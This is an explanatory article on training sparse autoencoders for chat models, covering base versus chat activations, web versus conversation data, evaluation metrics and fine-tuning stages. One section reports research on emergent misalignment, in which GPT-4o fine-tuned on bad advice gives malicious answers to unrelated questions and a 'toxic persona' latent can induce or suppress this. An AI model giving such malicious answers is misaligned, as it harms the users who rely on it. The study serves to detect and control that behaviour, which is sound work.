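# Training sparse autoencoders on chat models: how training data and fine-tuning stage change the features found

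## What a sparse autoencoder learns from a chat model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it predicts the next word. The SAE rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, and many of the entries match something a person can name, such as a language or a kind of request. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces them to decades of research on sparse coding and dictionary learning. By mid-2024, researchers had trained SAEs on models with billions of parameters.

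*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives a simple example of how an SAE can be used. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, prompted in English, mixed Chinese into its reply. The team ran the reply through an SAE, ranked the dictionary entries by how strongly they were active, and found entry 6159, which responds to Chinese text, near the top. When they suppressed that entry during generation, the model still answered in English but no longer mixed in Chinese.

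Developers make a chat model by training a base model further. To train an SAE for a chat model, researchers have to choose which of the two models supplies the activations and what text to run through it. These choices change the dictionary of features the SAE learns, but published work often uses the same name for SAEs trained in quite different ways.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the residual stream. In Qwen3-8B, it is 4,096 numbers long and passes through 36 layers. The model predicts the next token from the final vector.

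In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens and the MLP works on one token at a time. Both add their outputs to the residual stream. Researchers train SAEs on either output, but more often on the stream itself. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, describes the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones. An error in reconstructing the stream therefore affects everything downstream, while even a large error in one attention output changes the stream only slightly, because that output is one of many added together.

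The individual numbers in these vectors are hard to interpret because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. The standard explanation, superposition, is that the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If that is right, the vector at each token is roughly a sum of a few feature directions from a much larger set, and an SAE is an attempt to recover that set. This remains a hypothesis, and Lieberum and colleagues propose it only for "a significant fraction" of a model's activations.

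### How the autoencoder works

Take one residual-stream vector $x$. The SAE turns it into a list of mostly zero activations $f(x)$, and then turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each dictionary entry. Multiplying a row by $x$ gives a score for how well $x$ matches that entry, and the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the score up or down. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero. Each entry also has a column in the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in the residual stream. The SAE multiplies the direction of each active entry by its activation, sums the results, and adds a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$. For Qwen3-8B, the Qwen Team used about 64,000 entries, sixteen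 times the dimension of $x$, and allowed only 50 or 100 of them to be active on any token.

Training adjusts the two matrices and the biases to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The squared distance measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. $S$ measures how much of the dictionary is in use, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that counts. Without some pressure towards sparsity, an SAE with more entries than the vector has dimensions could copy the vector perfectly without learning anything. But sparsity trades off against accuracy, since a dictionary of a given size reconstructs the vector less well with fewer active entries.

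People assign meanings to the dictionary's entries after training, usually by reading the passages on which an entry is most active, because the loss doesn't measure meaning. The loss is an average over the vectors the trainer collected, so training fits the dictionary only to those vectors, and a concept that rarely comes up in them may get no entry.

Earlier papers used "feature" both for an entry in the SAE's dictionary and for a concept in the model. Lieberum and colleagues, and later *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), call the dictionary entry a *latent* and keep *feature* for the concept. The distinction matters here because a chat model may well have a feature that a particular SAE has no latent for.

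SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the four common methods:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative scores to zero and adds the sum of all the activations to the loss, which pushes weak ones down to nothing.
- TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty.
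- BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, $k$ per token on average, so some tokens get more latents than others.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets any score below it to zero, and adds a penalty for the number of latents still active.

Each of these methods has a drawback. The L1 penalty grows with the size of an activation, so it shrinks every activation towards zero, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. TopK avoids the shrinkage but uses the same number of latents for every token, however much information the token carries. When the number could vary, Bussmann and colleagues' SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. BatchTopK makes a token's latents depend on which other tokens share its batch, so Bussmann and colleagues replace the rule with one fixed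 threshold after training. JumpReLU requires an approximate gradient, because a hard threshold has no useful slope, and trainers often need several runs to reach the sparsity they want.

Latents can also die, meaning they stop activating altogether. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of a dictionary's latents died without preventive measures. Better initialisation and an extra loss term that reactivates dead latents reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents.

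### From base model to chat model

A base model has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

To make a chat model, developers first apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains a base model to imitate the replies in a collection of example conversations. They then apply preference training or reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own replies, people or other programs compare or score them, and training makes replies like the higher-rated ones more likely. Publishers label the result "chat", "instruct", "instruction-tuned" or "IT", and sometimes label the base model "PT", for pretrained. Both stages adjust the existing network's weights without changing the number of layers or the length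 of the residual stream vectors. An SAE trained on either the base or the chat model will therefore run on the other, but it may not reconstruct the other's activations well.

A chat model receives a single stream of tokens, so it needs a chat template to mark who is speaking. Suppose a user types "Name a prime number above 90." In the format that Qwen models use, the model receives a special token that opens a turn, the word "user", a line break, the user's sentence, and a special token that closes the turn. The input ends with another opening token, the word "assistant" and a line break. The model then generates "97", or a longer answer, followed by the closing token. This generated response is called a rollout.

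Template tokens are unrelated to the topic of a conversation, but they produce activations like any other token, sometimes very large ones. When Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on a chat model, they left out the tokens that open the user's turn, partly because their activation vectors were much longer than those of other tokens and identical in every document.

### Three measurements and what they hide

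L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. A lower L0 is meant to indicate a simpler description, but it doesn't measure whether the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one latent each, by having a separate latent for every possible vector, but it would reveal no structure. L0 also depends on the text used to measure it. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a study of a small Qwen chat model, an SAE trained on the Pile (a public collection of web pages and other documents) had an L0 of 63 on the Pile and 75 on conversations.

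Explained variance compares the SAE's squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

The fraction being subtracted is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Because the errors are squared, a few very large activations can determine the result. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. Nearly all the variance in that model lies along one direction because of a few enormous values. The SAEs reconstructed that direction almost perfectly but left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. If $w$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, the FVU across the other directions is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported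 FVU. This factor is about 890 for this model but closer to 2 for the SAEs that McDougall and colleagues released, so the size of the problem varies greatly between SAEs.

A few very large activations can also sharply lower an SAE's score. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) applied an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to the chat version. The SAE explained 60.9% of the variance with unusually long activation vectors excluded, and 32.2% with them included. Those vectors came from about 0.2% of the tokens.

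Cross-entropy (CE) loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions. CE loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. The experimenter replaces the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction, lets the model carry on, and places the resulting loss on a scale that runs from a vector of zeros (0%) to the untouched model (100%):

$$\text{CE loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zeros}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zeros}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

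Setting the residual stream to zero destroys the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction scores well against that baseline. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2% against this baseline on GPT-4, but the loss with the SAE in place was what one would expect from a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Chat data makes SAEs look even better on this score. When the chat version of Mistral-7B processed its own rollouts, its loss was only 0.16, because it was predicting text to which it had itself assigned the highest probability. Splicing in an SAE raised the loss to 0.46, and replacing the activations with zeros raised it to 12.92, so the formula gives a recovery of 97.7%. On the users' prompts the same SAE scored 100.9%, meaning the loss was lower with the reconstruction than with the original activations. Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much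 into that figure, because instruction fine-tuning does not train a model to predict the user's words. The increase in loss is easier to interpret, and Lieberum and colleagues use it as their main measure of fidelity. But a feature that rarely changes the next token hardly affects this measure, and they suspect that some of the features a model acquires in chat training are like that. They also say that the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

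### Two choices and four kinds of SAE

An SAE can be trained on activations from the base model or the chat model, and the text used to produce them can be web text or conversations. "Web text" here means the kinds of documents used in pretraining, including books and code. These two choices give four kinds of SAE, and "chat SAE" could describe any of the three that involve the chat model, conversations, or both.

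Kissane and colleagues use "chat SAE" for SAEs trained on a chat model's activations, but the text they ran through the model was the Pile. McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 on conversations, with prompts from public collections and replies generated by the Gemma models. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a follow-up from Kissane's group, includes an SAE trained on a base model's activations on conversations, which anyone who names SAEs by their training text would also call a chat SAE. That study is especially useful because it covers all four combinations of base or chat model and Pile or conversation text for Qwen 1.5 0.5B. All four SAEs have 32,768 latents and the same training settings, and all the text, including the Pile, went through the model in Qwen's chat format.

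Readers also can't reliably tell from a public release's name which model and text its SAEs were trained on. Lieberum and colleagues trained their "IT" SAEs on a chat model's activations, but the text consisted of pretraining documents placed inside the chat template as if a user had typed them. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a release called Qwen3-Instruct SAE on educational web pages and tested it on refusals. The Qwen Team trained SAEs on six base models and one chat model, all with pretraining data, and the file names identify the chat model's SAEs only by omitting the word "Base". In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of seven chat models, using the Pile for some and conversations for others.

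| | Web text | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's activations | Lieberum and colleagues, main release; the Qwen Team, six models | *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, one of its four SAEs |
| Chat model's activations | Kissane and colleagues, "chat SAE"; Lieberum and colleagues, "IT" SAEs; He and colleagues | McDougall and colleagues, "IT" SAEs; Li and colleagues, main method |

From here on, *base-model SAE* and *chat-model SAE* refer to the model that supplied the activations, and *web-trained* and *chat-trained* refer to the text that model processed. Kissane and colleagues' "chat SAE" is thus a web-trained chat-model SAE.

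Some SAEs start training in one cell and finish in another. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned already trained base-model SAEs on conversations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes the same approach for OpenAI's GPT-4o, with training first on the base model and pretraining text, then on the chat model and chat-formatted conversations. Such an SAE is named after the cell where it finished training.

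## Choosing between base-model and chat-model activations

Most public SAEs are trained on base models, and training a new set for every chat model takes a lot of computing time. A base-model SAE can usually reconstruct a chat model's activations well enough for the model to keep working normally. It is less reliable for finding what chat training changed. Researchers at OpenAI successfully used one for a similar purpose on GPT-4o, but another group got nothing interpretable from one on Gemma 2 2B.

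It is already common to use base-model SAEs on chat models. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of safety behaviour across languages, applies the base-model SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues released to all 42 layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It cites transfer tests from 2024 as justification. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) uses base-model SAEs on three chat models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The 2024 tests mostly measured reconstruction, so they support some of these uses better than others.

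### The first transfer test

Kissane and colleagues ran the first test in July 2024, on Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. For each model, they trained one SAE on the base version's activations and one on the chat version's, using the same middle layer of the residual stream and the same text, the Pile. Then they ran each SAE on the other version's activations. The Mistral results below come from layer 16, with about 131,000 latents per SAE. They exclude tokens with unusually long activation vectors, and the text had no chat template.

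| SAE trained on | Applied to | L0 | Increase in CE loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 95 | 0.12 | 68.1% |
| Chat model | Base model | 72 | 0.28 | 52.6% |
| Chat model | Chat model | 101 | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Base model | Chat model | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |

The last two rows matter most for studying the chat model. Splicing in the base-model SAE raises CE loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the chat model's own SAE. The two SAEs look almost equal when measured by CE loss recovered, at 98.85% and 99.01% respectively.

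In the other two columns, the base-model SAE is less accurate and less sparse than the chat model's own SAE. It leaves 39.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 30.8%, so its squared error is about a quarter larger. It also uses 25 more latents per token.

The verdict therefore depends on the metric, which should be chosen to suit the intended use. If an experiment only needs the chat model to keep predicting sensibly with the SAE in place, 0.10 is about as good as 0.08. If a researcher plans to read the list of active latents as an account of what the model represents, the extra latents are a concern, because they probably mean that the dictionary lacks a compact description for some vectors and is reconstructing them from several latents.

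Transfer from chat to base is clearly worse than from base to chat. On the base model, the chat-model SAE increases loss more than twice as much as the base model's own SAE does, and explained variance is more than 15 percentage points lower. Kissane and colleagues don't explain the asymmetry. It matters little in practice, since people rarely want to use a chat-model SAE to study the base model, but it means the table doesn't simply show that the two models share their features.

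The two Mistral SAEs were also tested on about 50 instructions and the chat model's replies to them. On the replies, the base-model SAE raised the loss by 0.33 and explained 49.7% of the variance, while the chat-model SAE raised the loss by 0.30 and explained 54.4%. Both SAEs did much worse than on the Pile, even the one trained on the chat model. On the instructions, the gap in explained variance was wider, with 52.3% for the base-model SAE and 62.6% for the chat-model SAE. The base-model SAE also used 147 latents per token there, compared with 95 for the chat-model SAE.

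Kissane and colleagues took these results as evidence that the residual streams of base and chat models are often extremely similar, and suggested that base-model SAEs can probably interpret and steer chat models without retraining. The measurements support the first claim better than the second. The researchers tested one middle layer per model and left a feature-by-feature comparison for future work.

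### Outlier tokens and Gemma v1

The table leaves out the tokens on which transfer failed. In every model Kissane and colleagues examined, less than 1% of tokens had activation vectors several times longer than the rest, and neither SAE could reconstruct the other model's outliers. Many of these outliers were the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a special token that the software places before the text.

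Including these outliers raised the mean squared error of Mistral's base-model SAE on the chat model from 1,327 to 724,350. Its L0 rose from 126 to 170, and the loss increase grew from 0.10 to 0.14. The same tokens barely affected the chat-model SAE, which explained 69.4% of the variance with them included.

An SAE can therefore learn the outliers of the model it trains on, but fine-tuning seems to change which tokens become outliers. In base Mistral, 63% of outliers were BOS tokens and 26% were the first line break in a text. In the chat version, 53% were BOS tokens and 46% were line breaks. In base Qwen, every outlier was a BOS token, while in the chat version 71% were other tokens, all within the first ten positions. Kissane and colleagues repaired the Mistral SAE by training it on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, compared with 800 million tokens in the original training.

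The problem persists in models newer than those of 2024. *Qwen-Scope* filtered out activations of extreme length during training and found them most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* describes how overlooking such activations causes errors with Llama SAEs. These SAEs require activations rescaled to a standard length, and including the BOS token in the average that sets the scale makes the latents' activations meaningless. Checking this rescaling is therefore a sensible first step when using someone else's SAE.

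The SAE trained on the Gemma v1 2B base model didn't transfer to the chat version, even with the outliers removed. Lieberum compared the weights of the two versions and found that they differed far more than in other pairs of base and chat models. Kissane and colleagues attributed the failure to this difference.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project published that September, measured a similar contrast. It tested public base-model SAEs on a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems and a version of Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code. The Python model started from Gemma's chat version, so it was two fine-tuning steps away from the base model.

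| | Mistral base | Mistral, mathematics | Gemma v1 base | Gemma v1, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 83 | 90 | 54 | 85 |
| Increase in CE loss | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
| Explained variance | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.97 | −10.27 |

In the Mistral columns, as with the chat model, loss barely changes but explained variance clearly drops. For Gemma, an explained variance of −10.27 means the SAE's error was about eleven times that of always guessing the average activation. Nearly half of the Gemma SAE's latents never activated on the base model, but almost all of them did on the Python model, though only weakly.

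Before applying the SAEs, the project ran the same text through each fine-tuned model and its base model and compared the activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. This check takes little compute because it doesn't need an SAE. It predicted the outcome here, but two cases aren't enough to establish a threshold.

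The project also correlated the activations of about a thousand latents from each SAE across the two versions of the model. The mean correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. About a tenth of the Gemma latents still correlated above 0.8, so a few latents may keep their meaning even when the dictionary as a whole has stopped working. All these measurements used the text the SAEs were originally trained on, so they don't show how the SAEs would do on mathematics or code, which the models were fine-tuned to handle.

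### More models and more layers

The problem with Gemma v1 did not recur with Gemma 2. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tested a base-model SAE for Gemma 2 2B on 409,000 tokens of web text. It increased loss by 0.863 on the base model and 0.886 on the chat model, and they concluded that the SAE transfers. The difference of only 0.02 supports that conclusion, but an increase of more than 0.8 is large on either model, so good transfer does not show that the SAE itself is good.

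Lieberum and colleagues made a better comparison because they trained SAEs on both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B. They generated 1,024 replies with the chat model and reconstructed its activations with each kind of SAE. The base-model SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the chat-model SAEs did. The gap was larger when measured by FVU, as it had been on Mistral.

Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between FVU and loss comes from chat features that have little effect on the next token. Fine-tuning might mostly re-weight features that the base model already has and add some of these new ones. A base-model SAE would miss the new features, which would raise the FVU but hardly change the loss. If they are right, a good loss score is not evidence that a base-model SAE has captured the features specific to a chat model, which are often the ones a researcher wants.

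Neither these two tests nor Kissane's shows whether the middle of the network is typical. *Llama Scope* (2024), a release of base-model SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, covers all 32 layers. Its developers ran about 4,000 real chat histories through the chat version and applied two sizes of SAE at every layer. Only the SAEs at the last layer did noticeably worse.

At layer 15, the larger SAE raised the loss by 0.162 on the base model and by 0.090 on the chat model. The developers think the increase was smaller on the chat model because predicting chat text is less sensitive to small errors in the activations, and they warn against concluding that the SAE suits the chat model better. Their test shows that the base-model SAEs still work on the chat model, but they had no chat-model SAEs to compare with, so they couldn't measure how much better an SAE trained on the chat model would be.

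*DLM-Scope* (2026) makes that comparison at six layers of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills in the tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The researchers trained matching SAEs on the base and instruction-tuned versions and inserted each into the instruction-tuned one. At the first five of these layers, the two SAEs gave nearly identical results, and this largely held when the model was writing replies. At the deepest layer, the base-model SAE raised the loss by much more than the instruction-tuned SAE did.

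Two quite different models thus show the same exception at the end of the network. *DLM-Scope* suggests that the deepest layer is more sensitive to instruction tuning. This is plausible because the last layers are closest to the model's output, but nobody has tested it directly. A chat-model SAE is the safer choice for studying the final layer.

### Separating the model from the text

Switching from a base model on web pages to a chat model on conversations changes both the model and the data. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) changed them one after the other. They studied six models, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of each network's depth. Their base-model SAEs had 65,536 latents, with 100 active on each token, and were trained on 2 billion tokens of web text. The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public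 collection of a million chats with language models.

Giving the base model conversations instead of web text raised the FVU of the base-model SAEs by about 5%. Keeping the conversations but replacing the base model with the chat model added another 2 to 3%. In these experiments, switching to unfamiliar text raised FVU about twice as much as switching to an unfamiliar model.

There are reasons to be cautious about that ratio. Galichin and colleagues made the changes in only one order, and the second change might have had a different effect if they had made it first. Kissane and colleagues changed only the model, on web text, and explained variance for Mistral fell by about 7 percentage points, more than Galichin and colleagues attribute to the model. The figures don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different models and different kinds of SAE, but the 2 to 3% figure can't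 be assumed to hold for other models and SAEs.

The Qwen2.5 models barely followed the pattern, as their base-model SAEs lost very little at either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which would make its base models more like chat models. If so, base models differ a good deal in how much they already resemble assistants, and a transfer result for one family is weak evidence about another.

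As a ceiling, they trained chat-model SAEs on conversations, and the transferred SAEs came out about 9% worse. The chat-model SAEs saw only 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter of what the base-model SAEs saw, so equal training would probably have widened the gap. The gap reflects a difference in training text as well as in model, because the base-model SAEs were trained on web text. Some of it would remain if one switched to the chat model but kept training on web text.

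### Similar activations or reused latents

Kissane and colleagues argued that base-model SAEs transfer to chat models because the activations are nearly the same in both. Galichin and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete. They propose *feature drift*, in which fine-tuning changes when and how strongly existing features activate, but the features stay useful. A base-model SAE could then reconstruct a chat model's activations even where they differ from the base model's, by combining the same latents differently.

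To test this, they ran 10 million tokens of web text through both versions of each model and kept only the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The median share of tokens kept across models was 13.0% in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle layers and 12.7% in the late layers. If the SAEs work on both versions only because the activations are similar, they should fail on these tokens.

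The *Explained Ratio* (ER) compares two errors on each token:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}\big(x_{\text{chat}},\ \text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\big)}{\text{MSE}\big(x_{\text{chat}},\ x_{\text{base}}\big)}$$

The ratio divides the mean squared error of the SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation by the error from using the base model's activation as the reconstruction. A ratio below 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the SAE must have captured some difference between the models. Galichin and colleagues found ratios from 0.3 to 0.7.

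The *Intersection Ratio* (IR) compares the sets of latents that are active on the same token in the two models, $f_{\text{base}}$ and $f_{\text{chat}}$:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|}$$

The overlap score is 1 when the same latents are active in both models and 0 when none are shared. The results ran from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, the two sets shared between 18 and 67 latents. A low score could also come from an SAE that represents the chat model badly and picks latents almost at random, but Galichin and colleagues rule this out because reconstruction gets only 7 to 9% worse. They conclude that the chat model is using other latents from the same dictionary.

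The ER is good evidence that similarity isn't the full explanation, but the test is easier to pass than it looks. The filter keeps only pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.9 or less. If two such vectors have equal length, the squared distance between them is at least 20% of their squared length, so an SAE with an error below 20% will pass on every such pair. The result shows that the dictionary still works reasonably well where the models diverge. But the remaining error is 30 to 70% as large as the difference between the models, which leaves plenty of room for things the dictionary cannot express, so the result doesn't settle whether fine-tuning also creates new features.

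The IR is harder to interpret because the filter selected tokens whose activations differ between the two models, so the active latents were bound to change somewhat. The study doesn't report how much overlap to expect between two equally distant activations from a single model. Similarity is also still enough to explain the other 83 to 87% of tokens. Both accounts seem to be right, but about different tokens.

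### Looking for what changed

Good reconstruction is only useful to an interpretability researcher if the latents help explain the model's behavior. The strongest evidence that they do comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). The OpenAI team studied how a model fine-tuned to give bad answers in one narrow area, such as car maintenance or computer security, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

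They trained an SAE on the base version of GPT-4o, using documents from its pretraining data, because they expected that the representations behind such a broad effect would form during pretraining. It was very large, with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active on each token, and 136 billion tokens of training text. They then applied it to the post-trained GPT-4o, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, in these steps:

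1. Run both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and subtract each latent's average activation before fine-tuning from its average afterwards.
2. Rank the latents by how much they rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Add each latent's direction to the original model's activations and see whether misaligned answers appear, then subtract it in the misaligned models and see whether they go away.
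4. Read the passages on which the surviving latents are most active.

Of the ten latents that remained, the strongest was one that Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent. In pretraining documents, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others related to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. In the fine-tuning domains the team examined, the change in this latent's activation was enough to separate every aligned model from every misaligned one. The activation also rose when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

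So a base-model SAE can find latents that control a post-trained model's behaviour. However, the comparison was easy in one important respect, because both models were post-trained and were separated by only a brief extra fine-tune. Any distortion from using a base-model SAE would have affected both models and should largely have cancelled out in the subtraction. Wang and colleagues say that longer fine-tuning might need other tools, such as crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two models at once.

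Dumas, Minder and Nanda tried something similar on the harder comparison, between a base model and its chat version. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025) they report applying a base-model SAE to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and searching for latents specific to the chat model. The latents they found were not interpretable. They list several possible reasons:

- The template tokens may distort the pattern of activations.
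- OpenAI's third step, which keeps only latents that affect the behaviour, may be essential.
- The base and chat models may differ too much.
- Their SAE may have been too small or trained too little.
- They trained it on a mixture of pretraining and chat data, whereas OpenAI used only pretraining data.

They didn't test these explanations against each other. The third and fourth fit the obvious differences between the two studies, which are the size of OpenAI's SAE and how similar its two models were. The fifth would be surprising if true, since it implies that including some conversations in the SAE's training data made it worse at finding features specific to a chat model.

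Dumas, Minder and Nanda also trained an SAE on the chat model's own activations, and the same search then found highly interpretable latents. This is the most direct argument for training a chat-model SAE, because it shows that the search method worked and the base-model dictionary was the problem. However, the result covers only one layer of one small model.

Knowing what to look for may help as well. OpenAI was looking for a particular misbehaviour and had prompts to provoke it, and when Galichin and colleagues looked specifically for refusal, they found useful latents with a base-model SAE on the same Gemma 2 2B. But the OpenAI team also ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, and the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. So an open-ended search can succeed, at least when the SAE is very large and the models are similar.

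### Which stage of training matters

A chat model is the product of several rounds of training. Supervised fine-tuning is followed by preference training, often direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches the model to favour the better of two replies. Then there may be reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematics or coding problems. An SAE trained on one checkpoint might still work after some of these rounds but not others.

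There is little evidence on this. None of the studies here runs the obvious experiment, which is to take one model with public checkpoints, train an SAE at each stage and test every SAE on every checkpoint. *DLM-Scope* comes closest, but it covers only one stage of fine-tuning (supervised fine-tuning), in a diffusion model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps one SAE fixed while fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, so any change in the latents must come from the model. But it starts from a chat model, and a fixed SAE can only detect changes along directions in its dictionary.

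The remaining evidence is indirect, and much of it suggests that supervised fine-tuning changes a model the most. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in Tülu 3 8B, a chat model with public checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning left 6.8% of the weights unchanged and DPO left 76.0% unchanged. These figures show how many weights changed but not by how much, and the case of Gemma v1 suggests that the size of the change is what breaks an SAE.

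*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) studies OLMo-2-7B at four checkpoints using probes, small classifiers trained here to read from the activations information the model had to track from earlier in its input. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off. The base model failed to recall the information 194 times in 400. Failures fell to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. According to the study, these results don't show at which stage the underlying representation formed.

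*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) estimates how many dimensions the activations of Tülu 3.1 effectively spread over. The number grew during supervised fine-tuning and DPO and shrank during RLVR. Reinforcement learning may therefore change activations differently from the other two stages, even if it changes fewer weights. How either change would affect an SAE is unknown.

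Only Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compare types of training at the level of dictionary features. They trained one copy of each of two base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, with supervised fine-tuning and another with reinforcement learning, using identical data. They then fitted a crosscoder jointly to each trained model and its base model. A crosscoder gives every latent a separate direction in each model, and the relative length of the two directions indicates how far the latent belongs to one model or the other.

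Most latents had directions of about equal length in the base and trained models, so the models shared most of their features after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning quickly introduced many specialised features, which stabilised early in training. Reinforcement learning made smaller changes that kept developing. The supervised models also lost more general ability. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a common-sense test fell from 77.6 to 30.1 after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 76.1 after reinforcement learning.

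If this account is right, a base-model SAE should fit a model trained by reinforcement learning better than one trained by supervised fine-tuning, but Shi and colleagues didn't test that. Their crosscoders also used an L1 penalty, which Dumas, Minder and Nanda found can make shared latents look specific to one model. This flaw affects the results for both kinds of training, so the contrast between them is more reliable than the number of specialised features. Both models also went straight from pretraining to a single kind of training on reasoning problems, whereas an ordinary chat model goes through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

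## Choosing between web text and conversations

An SAE trained on web pages and one trained on conversations will learn different dictionaries, even when the chat model and all the settings are the same. The difference looks small on standard measurements, but it can determine whether the dictionary has a latent for a concept that is common in conversations and rare on the web.

### Why a rare concept may get no latent

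A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and training adjusts them to lower the average loss over all tokens. What one latent contributes to that average is roughly

$$\text{value of a latent} \approx p \times g$$

where $p$ is the share of tokens on which the latent is active and $g$ is how much it lowers the loss when it is active. A concept that appears on very few tokens needs a very large $g$ to be worth a latent. Otherwise the loss falls further if the latent represents something more common.

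This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a user finishes asking for something harmful on one token in 10 million of web text and one in 10,000 of conversation, which is about one conversation in 33 if each is 300 tokens long. Suppose also that the least useful latent in the dictionary is active on one token in 100,000, and that every latent has the same $g$.

| | Web text | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
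| Frequency of the concept | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Occurrences in 400 million tokens | 40 | 40,000 |
| Value compared with the least useful latent | 0.01 times | 10 times |

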